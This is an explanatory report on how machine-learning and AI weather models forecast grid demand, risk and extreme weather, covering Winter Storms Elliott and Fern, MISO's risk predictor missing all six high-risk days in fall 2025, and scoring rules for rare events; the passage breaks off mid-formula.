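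The slope a network learns at the cold edge of its training data depends on very few days. If the coldest training days happened to be quiet holidays, the network might learn a slope of only 1 gigawatt per degree below −3°C, and would predict 123 gigawatts at −20°C. If they were unusually busy days, it might learn a slope of 4 gigawatts per degree and predict 174 gigawatts. These two networks differ by 51 gigawatts at −20°C but by at most 6 gigawatts within the training data, and only on the coldest days, so a hold-out test might barely distinguish them.

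Combining forecasts from several models, as PJM does, helps when some are too high and others too low. An equal mix of the tree and the first network gives 124 gigawatts, which is worse than the network alone. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if every forecast is too low, no weights can correct the result. Weights based on recent performance may also favour a model that does well in mild weather and badly in severe cold.

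A holiday correction can then add to the forecast error. Closed offices and schools reduce demand on a mild Christmas Eve, but people at home still need heat when it is bitterly cold. Most of the operators that FERC and NERC studied expected the holiday to lower demand, but found that it did not in the extreme cold.

### Winter Storm Fern

Three years after Elliott, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated demand in Winter Storm Fern. The storm began on 23 January 2026 and strained grids across the Midwest, Northeast and South for 19 days, POWER Magazine reports. Operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level. PJM had some of its highest demand ever, but its officials said they had still overestimated it, with relatively large forecasting errors, according to RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

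Texas also used less power than expected. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) gives two main reasons. Clouds kept parts of North Texas and the coast slightly warmer than forecast, which reduced heating, and widespread closures of schools and businesses lowered demand, especially during the day. ERCOT does not state the size of the error, so its account is not enough to tell whether the forecast was better or worse than in earlier storms.

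Closures therefore contributed to forecast errors in both directions. During Elliott, PJM's staff expected the holiday to reduce demand more than it did. During Fern, ERCOT's forecast allowed too little for closures caused by the storm itself. Unlike Christmas, a school closure decided the night before is not in a calendar that a model can use.

Fern also shows the risk of designing a remedy around one storm. Two of the eight operators in the Elliott inquiry, LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina, added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error, and they had the smallest average errors for 24 December. In Fern, the same practice would have made PJM's and ERCOT's overestimates larger. An operator may still want the margin, because preparing too many plants usually costs money while preparing too few can lead to load shedding. It is better to record the margin separately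 from the forecast, so that staff can tell later whether the model improved or the margin hid its errors.

The joint federal review of Fern and Gianna, another storm that winter, found that the grid had performed well, with fewer problems than in earlier storms. When FERC announced the review, it still listed better load forecasting among the ways to improve reliability, along with more gas infrastructure and closer coordination between the gas and electricity industries.

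### Replaying past storms

Developers can test a forecasting tool on a past storm. They give the tool only the information that operators had at a given time, such as the morning of 23 December 2022, and compare its forecasts with actual demand. Several shortcuts in this test make a model look better than it is.

The first requirement is to leave the whole storm out of training. Suppose the storm brings two days at −20°C to the invented region, and a developer includes every other hour of it in the training data. The tree then has a group of very cold hours with demand near 155 gigawatts, and it predicts the remaining hours almost perfectly. With the whole storm left out, the same method misses by 47 gigawatts. Developers must also choose the model's settings, ensemble weights and holiday corrections without using data from the storm. To reproduce what a tool could have done at the time,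 they must also exclude all later data.

The tool should also receive the weather forecasts issued before the storm, so someone must have archived them. Testing with measured temperatures instead removes an error that operators faced at the time. In Texas during Fern, it would hide the part of the overestimate that came from unexpected cloud. In the invented region, a weather forecast 4 degrees too warm would lower the neural network's prediction by 8 gigawatts, and a replay with measured temperatures would not show this error. Developers can run the test with both forecast and measured temperatures to separate errors in the weather forecast from errors in the demand model.

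The replay should also score forecasts at the times when operators have to commit plants, buy power or warn customers. At 5:45 a.m. on 24 December, PJM's forecast for 8 a.m. that day was only 1.37 percent too low. The error had been six times as large a day earlier, when operators had more options. A developer who reported only the 5:45 figure would hide that earlier error.

Developers should report the largest miss alongside the average error. PJM's average peak error of 2.20 percent for December 2022 includes both storm days. The average for the other 29 days is about 1.9 percent, so two misses of around 7 percent raised the monthly figure by only 0.3 percentage points. The direction of each miss also matters, because a model that is 7 percent too low in one storm and 7 percent too high in the next has an average signed error of zero, although it failed both times.

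Replaying a storm through the model alone leaves out the staff who adjust its forecasts. Asking them to forecast Elliott again would prove little because they already know how it turned out. Operators can instead save the raw model output, each manual change and the reason for it. For 24 December 2022, this record would show how much of the error came from the models and how much from the belief that the holiday would keep demand low.

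There are few storms to replay. FERC and NERC counted five cold-weather events in the 11 years through Elliott in which plant failures threatened the grid. In four of them, some operators forecast too little demand. With so small a sample, a tool that passed all five replays could still fail in as many as 45 percent of such storms. Testing on both Elliott and Fern is still useful, because a model that simply raises every cold-weather forecast would do better on Elliott and worse on Fern. The two storms would be a good test for the combination of smart-meter data and AI that FERC and NERC called a promising way to understand what drives demand.

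Operators can also plan for the errors they cannot remove. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, groups its past forecast errors by weather. It uses them to estimate how far demand, wind output and plant outages might depart from the forecast in each hour of the next seven days. Before and during Elliott, SPP used this method to commit several gigawatts of mostly gas-fired generation early. It still needed much more gas-fired capacity than the quick-starting units it had committed in advance. The method needs past errors from similar weather, and there are very few from cold as severe as Elliott's.

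## MISO's machine-learning predictor of high-risk days

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid and power markets across 15 US states and Manitoba, an area with 45 million people. Like its neighbour SPP, it plans for the forecast errors it cannot remove. MISO has trained a model to predict how far the next day will depart from plan, and since January 2024 it has used the model's output to help decide how much spare generation to hold. The model predicted none of the six days that turned out to be high-risk in fall 2025.

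### From forecast errors to a risk label

MISO clears a market each day for the next day's power. It then checks whether the scheduled plants can meet its own forecasts and calls up more if they cannot. MISO uses the term "net uncertainty" for the difference between this next-day plan and what happens in real time. Its five components are demand, wind, solar, generation availability, and scheduled imports and exports (Crowson, Billo and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty Management Panel*).

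Suppose demand is 2,000 megawatts above forecast, wind is 1,500 below, plants due to supply 3,000 fail, and imports exceed the plan by 500. Net uncertainty is 2,000 + 1,500 + 3,000 − 500, or 6,000 megawatts. According to MISO (2024), the usual industry method combines only the errors in demand, wind and solar, which would give 3,500 megawatts. The wider definition suits severe weather better, since plant failures did more damage than the demand forecast error in PJM during Winter Storm Elliott.

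MISO trains the model on past forecasts of demand, wind, solar output and weather, paired with the net uncertainty that followed. The model then predicts net uncertainty in megawatts for each hour of the next day, which MISO converts into a label of low, medium or high. MISO's *Load Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) calls the model deterministic, meaning it produces a single figure and no probability. A patent document for the platform, *Systems and Methods of an Uncertainty Platform for Risk Assessment*, covers both tree-based models and deep neural networks. If the version in service uses trees, it cannot predict a deviation larger than any in its training data.

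The label affects two kinds of reserve:

- The commitment threshold is the spare capacity that the next-day plan should contain. On a low-risk day it should cover 90 percent of deviations, on a medium-risk day 95 percent and on a high-risk day 99 percent. Crowson and colleagues equate these levels with 1.6, 2.0 and 2.6 standard deviations.
- Short-term reserve is capacity that plants can deliver within 30 minutes. It has a normal and a high requirement, and MISO applies the high one to hours with a high label.

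If the standard deviation were 3,000 megawatts, the threshold would be 4,800 megawatts on a low-risk day and 7,800 on a high-risk day. Mislabeling a high-risk day as low-risk could therefore leave the plan 3,000 megawatts short. The multiples also match a normal distribution. If net uncertainty has a heavier tail, as blackout sizes do, 2.6 standard deviations may cover less than 99 percent of deviations.

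MISO staff can hold more reserve than the model's risk label calls for. The model indicated high risk for Winter Storm Heather in January 2024, but MISO raised its extra reserve from 900 to 1,600 megawatts, to cover 99.7 percent of deviations, because the cold and precipitation resembled those of winter storms Uri and Elliott.

### Zero out of six

In December 2025 MISO gave its board the model's results for the fall. MISO's *Operations Report* (2025) lists six high-risk days and gives the model's accuracy as 92 percent overall and 0 percent on those days. The data cover the 84 days from 1 September to 23 November. A rule that never predicted a high-risk day would have been right on the 78 days that were not high-risk, or 93 percent of the total, slightly better than the model.

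High-risk days had a base rate of 7 percent, and when an event is this rare, overall accuracy mostly measures performance on the days when nothing happens. A confusion matrix avoids the problem by counting each combination of prediction and outcome separately. MISO did not publish one, and its report does not state how it computed accuracy or what made a day high-risk. If it scored each of the 84 days simply as high-risk or not, 92 percent must mean 77 correct days, because 76 would round to 90 percent and 78 to 93. The matrix would then be:

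| | High-risk day | Other day |
|---|---|---|
| Model warned | 0 | 1 |
| Model did not warn | 6 | 77 |

The model warned of none of the 6 high-risk days, a detection rate of 0 out of 6. Its precision, the share of warnings that proved right, is 0 out of 1. The count of one false alarm is inferred, and it would be wrong if MISO also counted confusions between low and medium risk or left out some days in November.

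Six days are too few to establish how poor the model is. The formula that gives an upper limit on a tool's failure rate after a perfect record also gives an upper limit on its detection rate after a run of misses. For six misses in a row, the true detection rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 percent. A model that normally caught half of all high-risk days would miss six in a row one time in 64. Both calculations assume that the days are independent. If the six days came from three spells of weather, and the model was either right or wrong for the whole of each spell, the upper limit would rise to 63 percent.

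The misses did little visible harm. MISO described fall 2025 as mild and needed no emergency measures. In mid-September it declared conservative operations, which lets it postpone maintenance, and warned its members that capacity was tight, so operators had other ways to recognise a difficult day. Milton's *IMM Quarterly Report* (2026), written for the firm that monitors MISO's markets, reports seven days that fall with shortages of operating reserves, including one shortage that lasted 40 minutes. These may not be the same days that MISO classed as high-risk. MISO acknowledged that the predictor needed improvement, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* (2026).

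MISO's report does not explain the misses. The trouble on those days may have come from equipment. On an average day that fall, 52 gigawatts of generation were out of service or running below full output, up from 45 a year earlier. Forecasts of demand, wind, sun and weather are little help in predicting which plants will break down on a mild day. They are more useful in severe cold, which makes many plants fail together.

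### How a useful tool can have lower accuracy

Suppose a tool had caught five of the six high-risk days and raised eight false alarms. It would have been right on 75 of the 84 days, or 89 percent, which is less accurate than never warning. But its detection rate would have been 83 percent and its precision 38 percent (5 of 13 warnings). Most operators would prefer it to the model with 92 percent accuracy.

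Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The imaginary tool raises a false alarm on about 10 percent of ordinary days. If the event it predicts occurred once a year instead of six times in a season, the same tool would raise about 37 false alarms and less than one correct warning a year, and its precision would fall to about 2 percent. An operator who sees 45 false alarms for each correct warning may reasonably stop acting on the warnings.

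The detection rate is also misleading on its own, because a tool that warns every day detects every high-risk day. Reviewing a tool only after bad days therefore favours exaggerated warnings, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A fair evaluation needs all four cells of the confusion matrix.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Operators can choose between more detections and fewer false alarms by comparing the cost of each error. Suppose preparing for a high-risk day costs $100,000, mostly for plants that turn out to be unnecessary, and being caught unprepared costs $2 million. A missed day then costs $1.9 million more than a correctly predicted one, or 19 times the cost of a false alarm.

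If *p* is the probability that tomorrow is high-risk, doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × $2 million. Preparing is cheaper whenever

p > 100,000 / 2,000,000 = 5 percent

This is a cost-weighted threshold. An operator who used it would prepare for many days that were 90 percent likely to be fine. Over a season like fall 2025, the costs would be:

| Rule | Warnings | Missed days | Total cost |
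|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 6 | $12.0 million |
| MISO's model, if the matrix above is right | 1 | 6 | $12.1 million |
| Warn every day | 84 | 0 | $8.4 million |
| Imaginary tool | 13 | 1 | $3.3 million |
| The same tool, set to warn more often | 36 | 0 | $3.6 million |

Warning every day is better than never warning because the base rate of 7 percent is above the 5 percent threshold. In the last row, catching the one remaining day takes 23 more warnings. Their success rate is about 4 percent, which is below the threshold, so they are not worth issuing.

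The answer depends on the costs. If being unprepared cost only $200,000, the threshold would be 50 percent, and never warning would cost $1.2 million, less than the $1.5 million cost of using the imaginary tool. Accuracy is the right score only in this case, where a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If being unprepared led to load shedding that cost $200 million, preparing would pay at any probability above 0.05 percent. The tool's probabilities would then have to be well calibrated at that level, and checking this would take many thousands of days with a stated risk of 1 in 2,000.

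MISO's model produces a forecast in megawatts rather than a probability, so MISO cannot apply a probability threshold of this kind. MISO can still move the cut-off at which a forecast counts as high, but it has to work out from past results how that would change the number of detections and false alarms.

### Two winter storms

MISO's best evidence for the model comes from Winter Storm Enzo in January 2025, when the average temperature across its territory fell to −14°C and demand came within about a gigawatt of its winter record. According to MISO's *2025-26 Winter Readiness Workshop* (2025), the model predicted high uncertainty for 20 to 22 January and correctly identified the 21st as the worst day. It forecast a deviation of 14.5 gigawatts. The actual deviation was 11 gigawatts, largely from unplanned plant outages. MISO had raised its short-term reserve to cover 99.7 percent of deviations.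 It used no emergency measures that day and paid about $1 million in uplift, which compensates plants when market prices do not cover their costs.

The forecast was 3.5 gigawatts too high, but this was the safer direction for an error, and the forecast led to the right preparations. Enzo's three days were all part of one storm, though, so they count as a single test of the model. The storm was also easy to predict, because MISO had a cold weather alert in force from 19 January. A simple rule that warned whenever the forecast temperature fell below a set level might have done as well, and MISO reports no comparison with one. It also doesn't give the labels for the rest of that winter, which would show how often the model raised false alarms.

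In *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026), MISO staff more broadly credit the reserves with better situational awareness and more efficient scheduling of plants. Both benefits are useful, but a grid can run efficiently for a season even if the model misses every high-risk day.

Winter Storm Fern went less well for MISO than Enzo had a year earlier. MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026) describes forecasting errors, plant outages and very little wind power, which averaged 3.1 gigawatts, compared with 15.4 during Enzo. On 24 January MISO twice reached the emergency step that allows it to buy emergency power, and PJM supplied some. RTO Insider's *MISO Details Pricing Issues, Slow Market Solves During Winter Max Gen Emergency* (2026) adds that MISO underestimated demand during Fern, while PJM and ERCOT overestimated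 it.

After Fern, MISO listed the uncertainty model among the things it had to improve, and it did so again that May in its *Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) Summer Reliability Forum* (2026). Neither presentation gives the label the model assigned to 24 January or its accuracy over the winter, so the public evidence on how the model performed during Fern is MISO's own judgement that it fell short.

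### From the peak hour to all 24

MISO's second lesson from Fern was to stop planning around the hour of highest demand. The emergency on 24 January began at half past midnight, and the storm's peak demand did not come until the 27th. A model that assesses only the peak hour can miss trouble at night, or in the evening when solar output drops.

In March 2026 MISO began using all 24 hours to set a day's risk label. Campbell (2026), in *Operationalizing Uncertainty*, explains that a day can now be labelled high because of either its peak hour or the number of medium and high hours it contains. On 16 March 2026 the peak hour, from 7 to 8 p.m., was medium, but the nine hours before it were all high. The old method would have labelled the day medium, but the new one labelled it high, which raised the target for spare capacity from 95 to 99 percent coverage. Campbell does not report how the day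 turned out, so the example does not show that the new label was correct.

With a second way to assign a high label, the model will probably warn more often, which should raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. If MISO applies the all-hours approach to outcomes too, more days will count as high-risk, and later scores will not be comparable with those from fall 2025.

The new version therefore needs its own track record. To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 80 percent of high-risk days, it would have to catch 14 in a row, since 0.8^14 is about 4 percent. At six such days a season, that would take less than a year. MISO can validate the model in normal operation because high-risk days are far more common than storms like Uri. Even if the model passed, MISO would not know how it would do in a storm worse than any in its training data.

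Campbell also reports that staff have limited insight into how much each component contributes to a label. MISO plans to model the components separately, which would let staff see whether a miss came from, say, the wind or the outage component.

### Penalising dangerous errors more heavily

Developers can also build the difference in costs into training. Training works by reducing a loss, a score that grows with the model's errors. Ordinary losses treat a prediction 100 megawatts too low and one 100 megawatts too high as equally bad. An asymmetric loss gives them different weights:

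loss = u × max(actual − predicted, 0) + o × max(predicted − actual, 0)

Here *u* is the penalty per megawatt for predicting too little, and *o* is the penalty per megawatt for predicting too much. With this loss, the best prediction is the level that the actual value stays below with probability u/(u + o). Equal penalties give the median. Setting *u* to 19 and *o* to 1 gives the 95th percentile, so the model learns to predict a level that the actual deviation exceeds only one time in 20.

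Stover, Karve and colleagues (2022), in *Just-In-Time Learning for Operational Risk Assessment in Power Grids*, tested a version of this on a simulated French grid with more than 6,500 connection points and about 2,000 generators. Estimating the risk of load shedding and reserve shortages during the day normally means simulating about 1,000 scenarios at roughly ten seconds each. The team trained surrogate models, one for each hour, that took milliseconds instead. Their "hazard-aware" loss weighted underpredictions by 1.05 and overpredictions by 1 when the grid was safe, and by 1.2 and 1.1 when it was not.

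In unsafe conditions, a neural network trained with an ordinary loss produced estimates of load shedding that were off by 35.2 percent on average. Training with the hazard-aware loss reduced the error to 28.9 percent. A random forest trained without the hazard-aware loss had an error of only 5.3 percent, so the type of model mattered much more than the loss in this test. The team chose the random forest.

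The weights may have been too mild to show what the method can do. A ratio of 1.2 to 1.1 moves the best prediction only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The team also used the same weights for every quantity, penalising predictions that were too low more than those that were too high. This suits load shedding, where predicting too little is dangerous, but not reserves, where predicting too much is dangerous. In the high-risk scenario, the new loss cut the network's error in the estimated cost of load shedding from $181,000 to $83,000, but raised its error in the estimated cost of reserve shortages from $90,000 to $109,000.

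The experiment provides little evidence about extreme events. It covered one day, 16 March 2018, and the team made its 2,500 training and test scenarios by taking different weighted averages of 100 similar past days. No test scenario therefore had higher demand than the highest of those days. The surrogates also did not account for failures of scheduled generators, which caused most of the deviation in Enzo. Stover and colleagues recommend simulating extra unsafe cases when the data contain too few, and list failures and extrapolation as subjects for further research.

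MISO's later work has concentrated on probabilistic forecasts. In May 2026 its researchers were exploring day-ahead models that would give a probability for each of a range of outcomes. An asymmetric loss fixes the balance between misses and false alarms during training, whereas a probabilistic forecast would let operators set it each day and lower the warning threshold when a storm makes a miss more harmful.

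## AI weather forecasts of hurricanes and record heat

Like most of the tools described so far, MISO's risk predictor takes weather forecasts as input. Weather-based predictions of demand, wind and solar output are critical inputs to day-ahead scheduling and real-time dispatch, according to *Learning the Weather-Grid Nexus via Weather-to-Voltage (W2V) Predictive Modeling* (2026). Utilities also use storm forecasts to estimate damage and decide where to send repair crews. Errors in a weather forecast can grow in the predictions based on it. Over much of a turbine's operating range, power rises with roughly the cube of wind speed, so a wind forecast 10 percent too low gives a power forecast about 27 percent too low.

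Conventional weather models solve the equations of atmospheric motion. AI weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next 6 or 12 hours, then repeat that step to forecast days ahead. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physical model. AI models run thousands of times faster than conventional ones and now match or beat them on average accuracy. Researchers still disagree about how well they forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

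### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model can forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They retrained FourCastNet, a model with public code, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 with the strongest tropical cyclones removed. Because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, the team removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. They also removed the two six-hour steps before each such moment, because the model trains on short sequences.

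They then tested the retrained models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For comparison, they prepared four other training sets:

| Training set | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| No strong cyclones | Category 3–5 cyclones worldwide, 25 percent of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
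| Random | The same amount of data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as the full set |
| No Western Pacific | Category 3–5 cyclones in that basin | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| No North Atlantic | Category 3–5 cyclones in that basin | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

The team trained 25 models, five on each training set, from different random starting values. They ran each model on each storm from 51 slightly different initial conditions, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set. The set with a random quarter of the data removed served as a control. Models trained on it did about as well as those trained on all the data, so having a quarter less data does not explain the failure.

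In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from models trained on the full and random sets had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. A forecaster relying on those models would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

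The same happened across all 20 storms. Models trained without strong cyclones followed a growing storm for about a day, until its pressure approached the 988 hPa limit of their training data, and then the forecast storm's growth slowed sharply. When started from a storm already past that limit, the models forecast that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

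Models whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better, forecasting that every test storm in that basin would intensify. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the one trained on all the data. It had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans.

Strong mid-latitude storms didn't help in the same way, although the training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many with pressures below 988 hPa. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from rising, condensing moist air, while mid-latitude storms draw theirs from temperature contrasts, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. This evidence suggests that a weather model may forecast a storm that is new to one region well if its training data include similar storms from elsewhere, but is much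 less likely to do so for a storm stronger than any of its kind in the data.

### Why overall accuracy did not reveal the failure

The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also predicted the tracks of the strongest storms about as well, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare.

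*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of grid points in global climate simulations. Errors at those points barely affect a weather model's global average error, just as one extreme day barely changes a demand model's average error over two years. Even if the weather model's errors doubled at all of those points, its root mean squared error would rise by only about 0.7 percent. The strongest cyclones cover far less area.

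Sun and colleagues used a hold-out test by severity, in which developers withhold all the most extreme cases from training rather than a random sample. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applies the same kind of test to StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers set a boundary based on duration and peak intensity and withheld all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey. However, they gave StormGen the information that each withheld storm belonged to an extreme regime, so the test shows whether the model can generate such a storm but not whether it can forecast one.

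Developers of a demand forecaster could do the same with temperature. They would remove every day colder than some limit from the training data, retrain the model, and test it on the removed days. They would compare it with a control model retrained after removing the same number of ordinary days. This would test the method of building models rather than the finished tool, which will train on all the cold days available. A good result would show that the method worked at temperatures somewhat outside its training range, but the next record may fall further outside that range.

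Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, a 2022 model that is old by the standards of the field. They chose it because it took less compute to retrain, though each of the 25 versions still took about a week on four high-end graphics processors. They expected newer models to have the same limit because those models learn in broadly the same way, but they described this as speculation.

Newer AI models forecast cyclones better in some respects. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. Each model produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent different ways the weather could develop. The team turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a probability map and scored the map at the storm's true position. The best model was FGN, the Google model behind the WeatherNext 2 forecasts. On 41 storms in 2025, it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble about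 90 percent of the time. However, the peak winds it forecast were too weak, so a utility that used it might send too few crews to the right counties. The models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the study doesn't show whether they could forecast a Category 5 storm without having trained on one.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

Testing existing models on record-breaking weather takes less computing than retraining a modern weather model 25 times. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi this way in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each of 244,450 land grid cells and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that went beyond those values, which gave 162,751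 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They found the same pattern in 2018 and concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.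 In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announcement (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Critics of this study accept its numbers but object to scoring forecasts only for times when a record was broken. Reviewing MISO's predictor only after bad days creates the same problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name.

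Suppose a town's July record is 40°C, and the same weather pattern occurs on 100 July days. The temperature reaches 43°C on 10 of them and 37°C on the other 90, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be hotter. One forecaster predicts 43°C every time. Another predicts the average, 37.6°C, every time. On the 10 record days, the first forecaster makes no error and the second is 5.4 degrees too low, so the first looks better. But over all 100 days, the first raises 90 false alarms and has a mean squared error of 32.4 (0.9 × 6²), ten times the second's 3.24.

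The second forecaster's method is also the one that many AI weather models learn. Their developers train them to minimise squared error. If the outcome has mean μ and variance σ², a forecast of *x* has an expected squared error of

(x − μ)² + σ²

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *x* equals μ. The best forecast under this rule is therefore the mean of the possible outcomes, even if that mean never occurs. In the town, the mean is 37.6°C, so the best forecast is below the record on all 100 days. HRES, by contrast, simulates one way the weather might go, so it sometimes predicts a record that does not occur.

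Selection can also explain why the AI models' errors grew with the record margin. Suppose the possible temperatures on certain days follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and a model correctly forecasts the mean. Outcomes above 40°C average about 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1 degrees too low on average. Outcomes above 42°C average about 42.7°C, so it is 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows without any failure to extrapolate. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

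Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They also compared detection rates with false alarms, and HRES again did better than the AI models. HRES still had smaller errors when they used only cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, so that the selection did not depend on the outcome. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, the result for temperature depended on which data they treated as the truth. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. For wind, HRES kept its advantage on observed records with either dataset.

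### The same forecasts under different scores

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, investigated how far the choice of score alone could change the result. The second author is the Zhang who led the earlier study. They took forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, at 708 start times in 2022, and applied several scores to the same cases. For record heat, the models made very different kinds of error:

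| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that proved false | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES detected the most records but forecast 50 percent more records than occurred. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES generally came first, as in the earlier study. They then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. By this measure, HRES did considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times, and false alarms made up 86 percent of its total error for heat.

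This second score has a bias of its own. Let *x* be the forecast and *y* the observed temperature, both measured in degrees above the record. A case contributes

- (x − y)² if both are above zero (a hit)
- y² if only the observation is above zero (a miss)
- x² − 2xy if only the forecast is above zero (a false alarm)
- 0 if neither is.

If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 38°C followed by an observed 42°C is a miss that adds 4 to the score, while a forecast of 42°C followed by an observed 38°C is a false alarm that adds 4 + 8, or 12. The false alarm counts three times as much even though both errors are 4°C. This imbalance is a mathematical consequence of rewarding forecasts of the mean, and Biegert and colleagues warn against reading it as a ratio of costs. Grid operators usually consider misses worse than false alarms. In the worked example for MISO's risk predictor, a missed day cost 19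 times as much as a false alarm.

A third approach is to recalibrate each model using the past relationship between its forecasts and outcomes, then compare how much information the forecasts contain. By this measure, no model was consistently best, although Pangu-Weather was generally worst. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly equal information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier study from the same group, had used this approach and rated GraphCast and Fuxi above HRES in most settings. The recalibration uses the same data as the test, so it measures how useful a model's forecasts could be after correction, not how useful the raw forecasts are to an operator who receives them.

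### Scoring probabilities

Much of this difficulty comes from forecasting a single value when the weather is uncertain. A probabilistic model can instead estimate how likely a record is. Statisticians evaluate such forecasts with "proper" scores, which forecasters cannot expect to improve by exaggerating.

The simplest is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability of an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score for one forecast is

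(p − o)²

A lower score is better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. In the town above, where 10 days in 100 break the record, a forecaster who says 10 percent every day averages 0.09, one who always says 100 percent averages 0.90, and one who always says zero averages 0.10. The 10 percent forecast scores best, but only by 0.01 over never warning, so small differences in the average score can matter a great deal for rare events.

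The Brier score treats a temperature 0.1 degrees above the record the same as one 5 degrees above it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes size into account. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be *z* or lower, and let 1{y ≤ z} equal 1 if the observed temperature *y* is *z* or lower, and 0 otherwise. The score is

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

For each *z*, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event "hotter than *z*", and the integral adds these up over all temperatures. To concentrate on extremes, the threshold-weighted version adds up only the part above a threshold *t*:

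twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the score with a record of 40°C and a normally distributed forecast with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the score is about 1.45°C, because the forecast gave too little probability to such heat. If it reaches only 38°C, the score is about 0.60°C, a penalty for the probability placed above the record. Forecasters gain no advantage by exaggerating, because every day stays in the average and the analyst sets the threshold in advance from historical data.

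Operators can rely on a model's probabilities only if they are calibrated, which a good average score does not guarantee. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that a forecast can be well calibrated overall but not in the tail. Suppose a model issues 10,000 temperature ranges that should each have a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome. If 9,000 of them do, the model passes the usual calibration check, even if the 1,000 misses include all 100 record days in the sample.

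Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proposed a stricter standard. In the form that the weather studies use, it has two conditions. Extremes must occur as often as the forecasts imply:

P(Y > t) = average of [1 − F(t)]

The forecasts must also be right about how far beyond the threshold the extremes go. For outcomes above *t*, the quantity

Fₜ(Y) = [F(Y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

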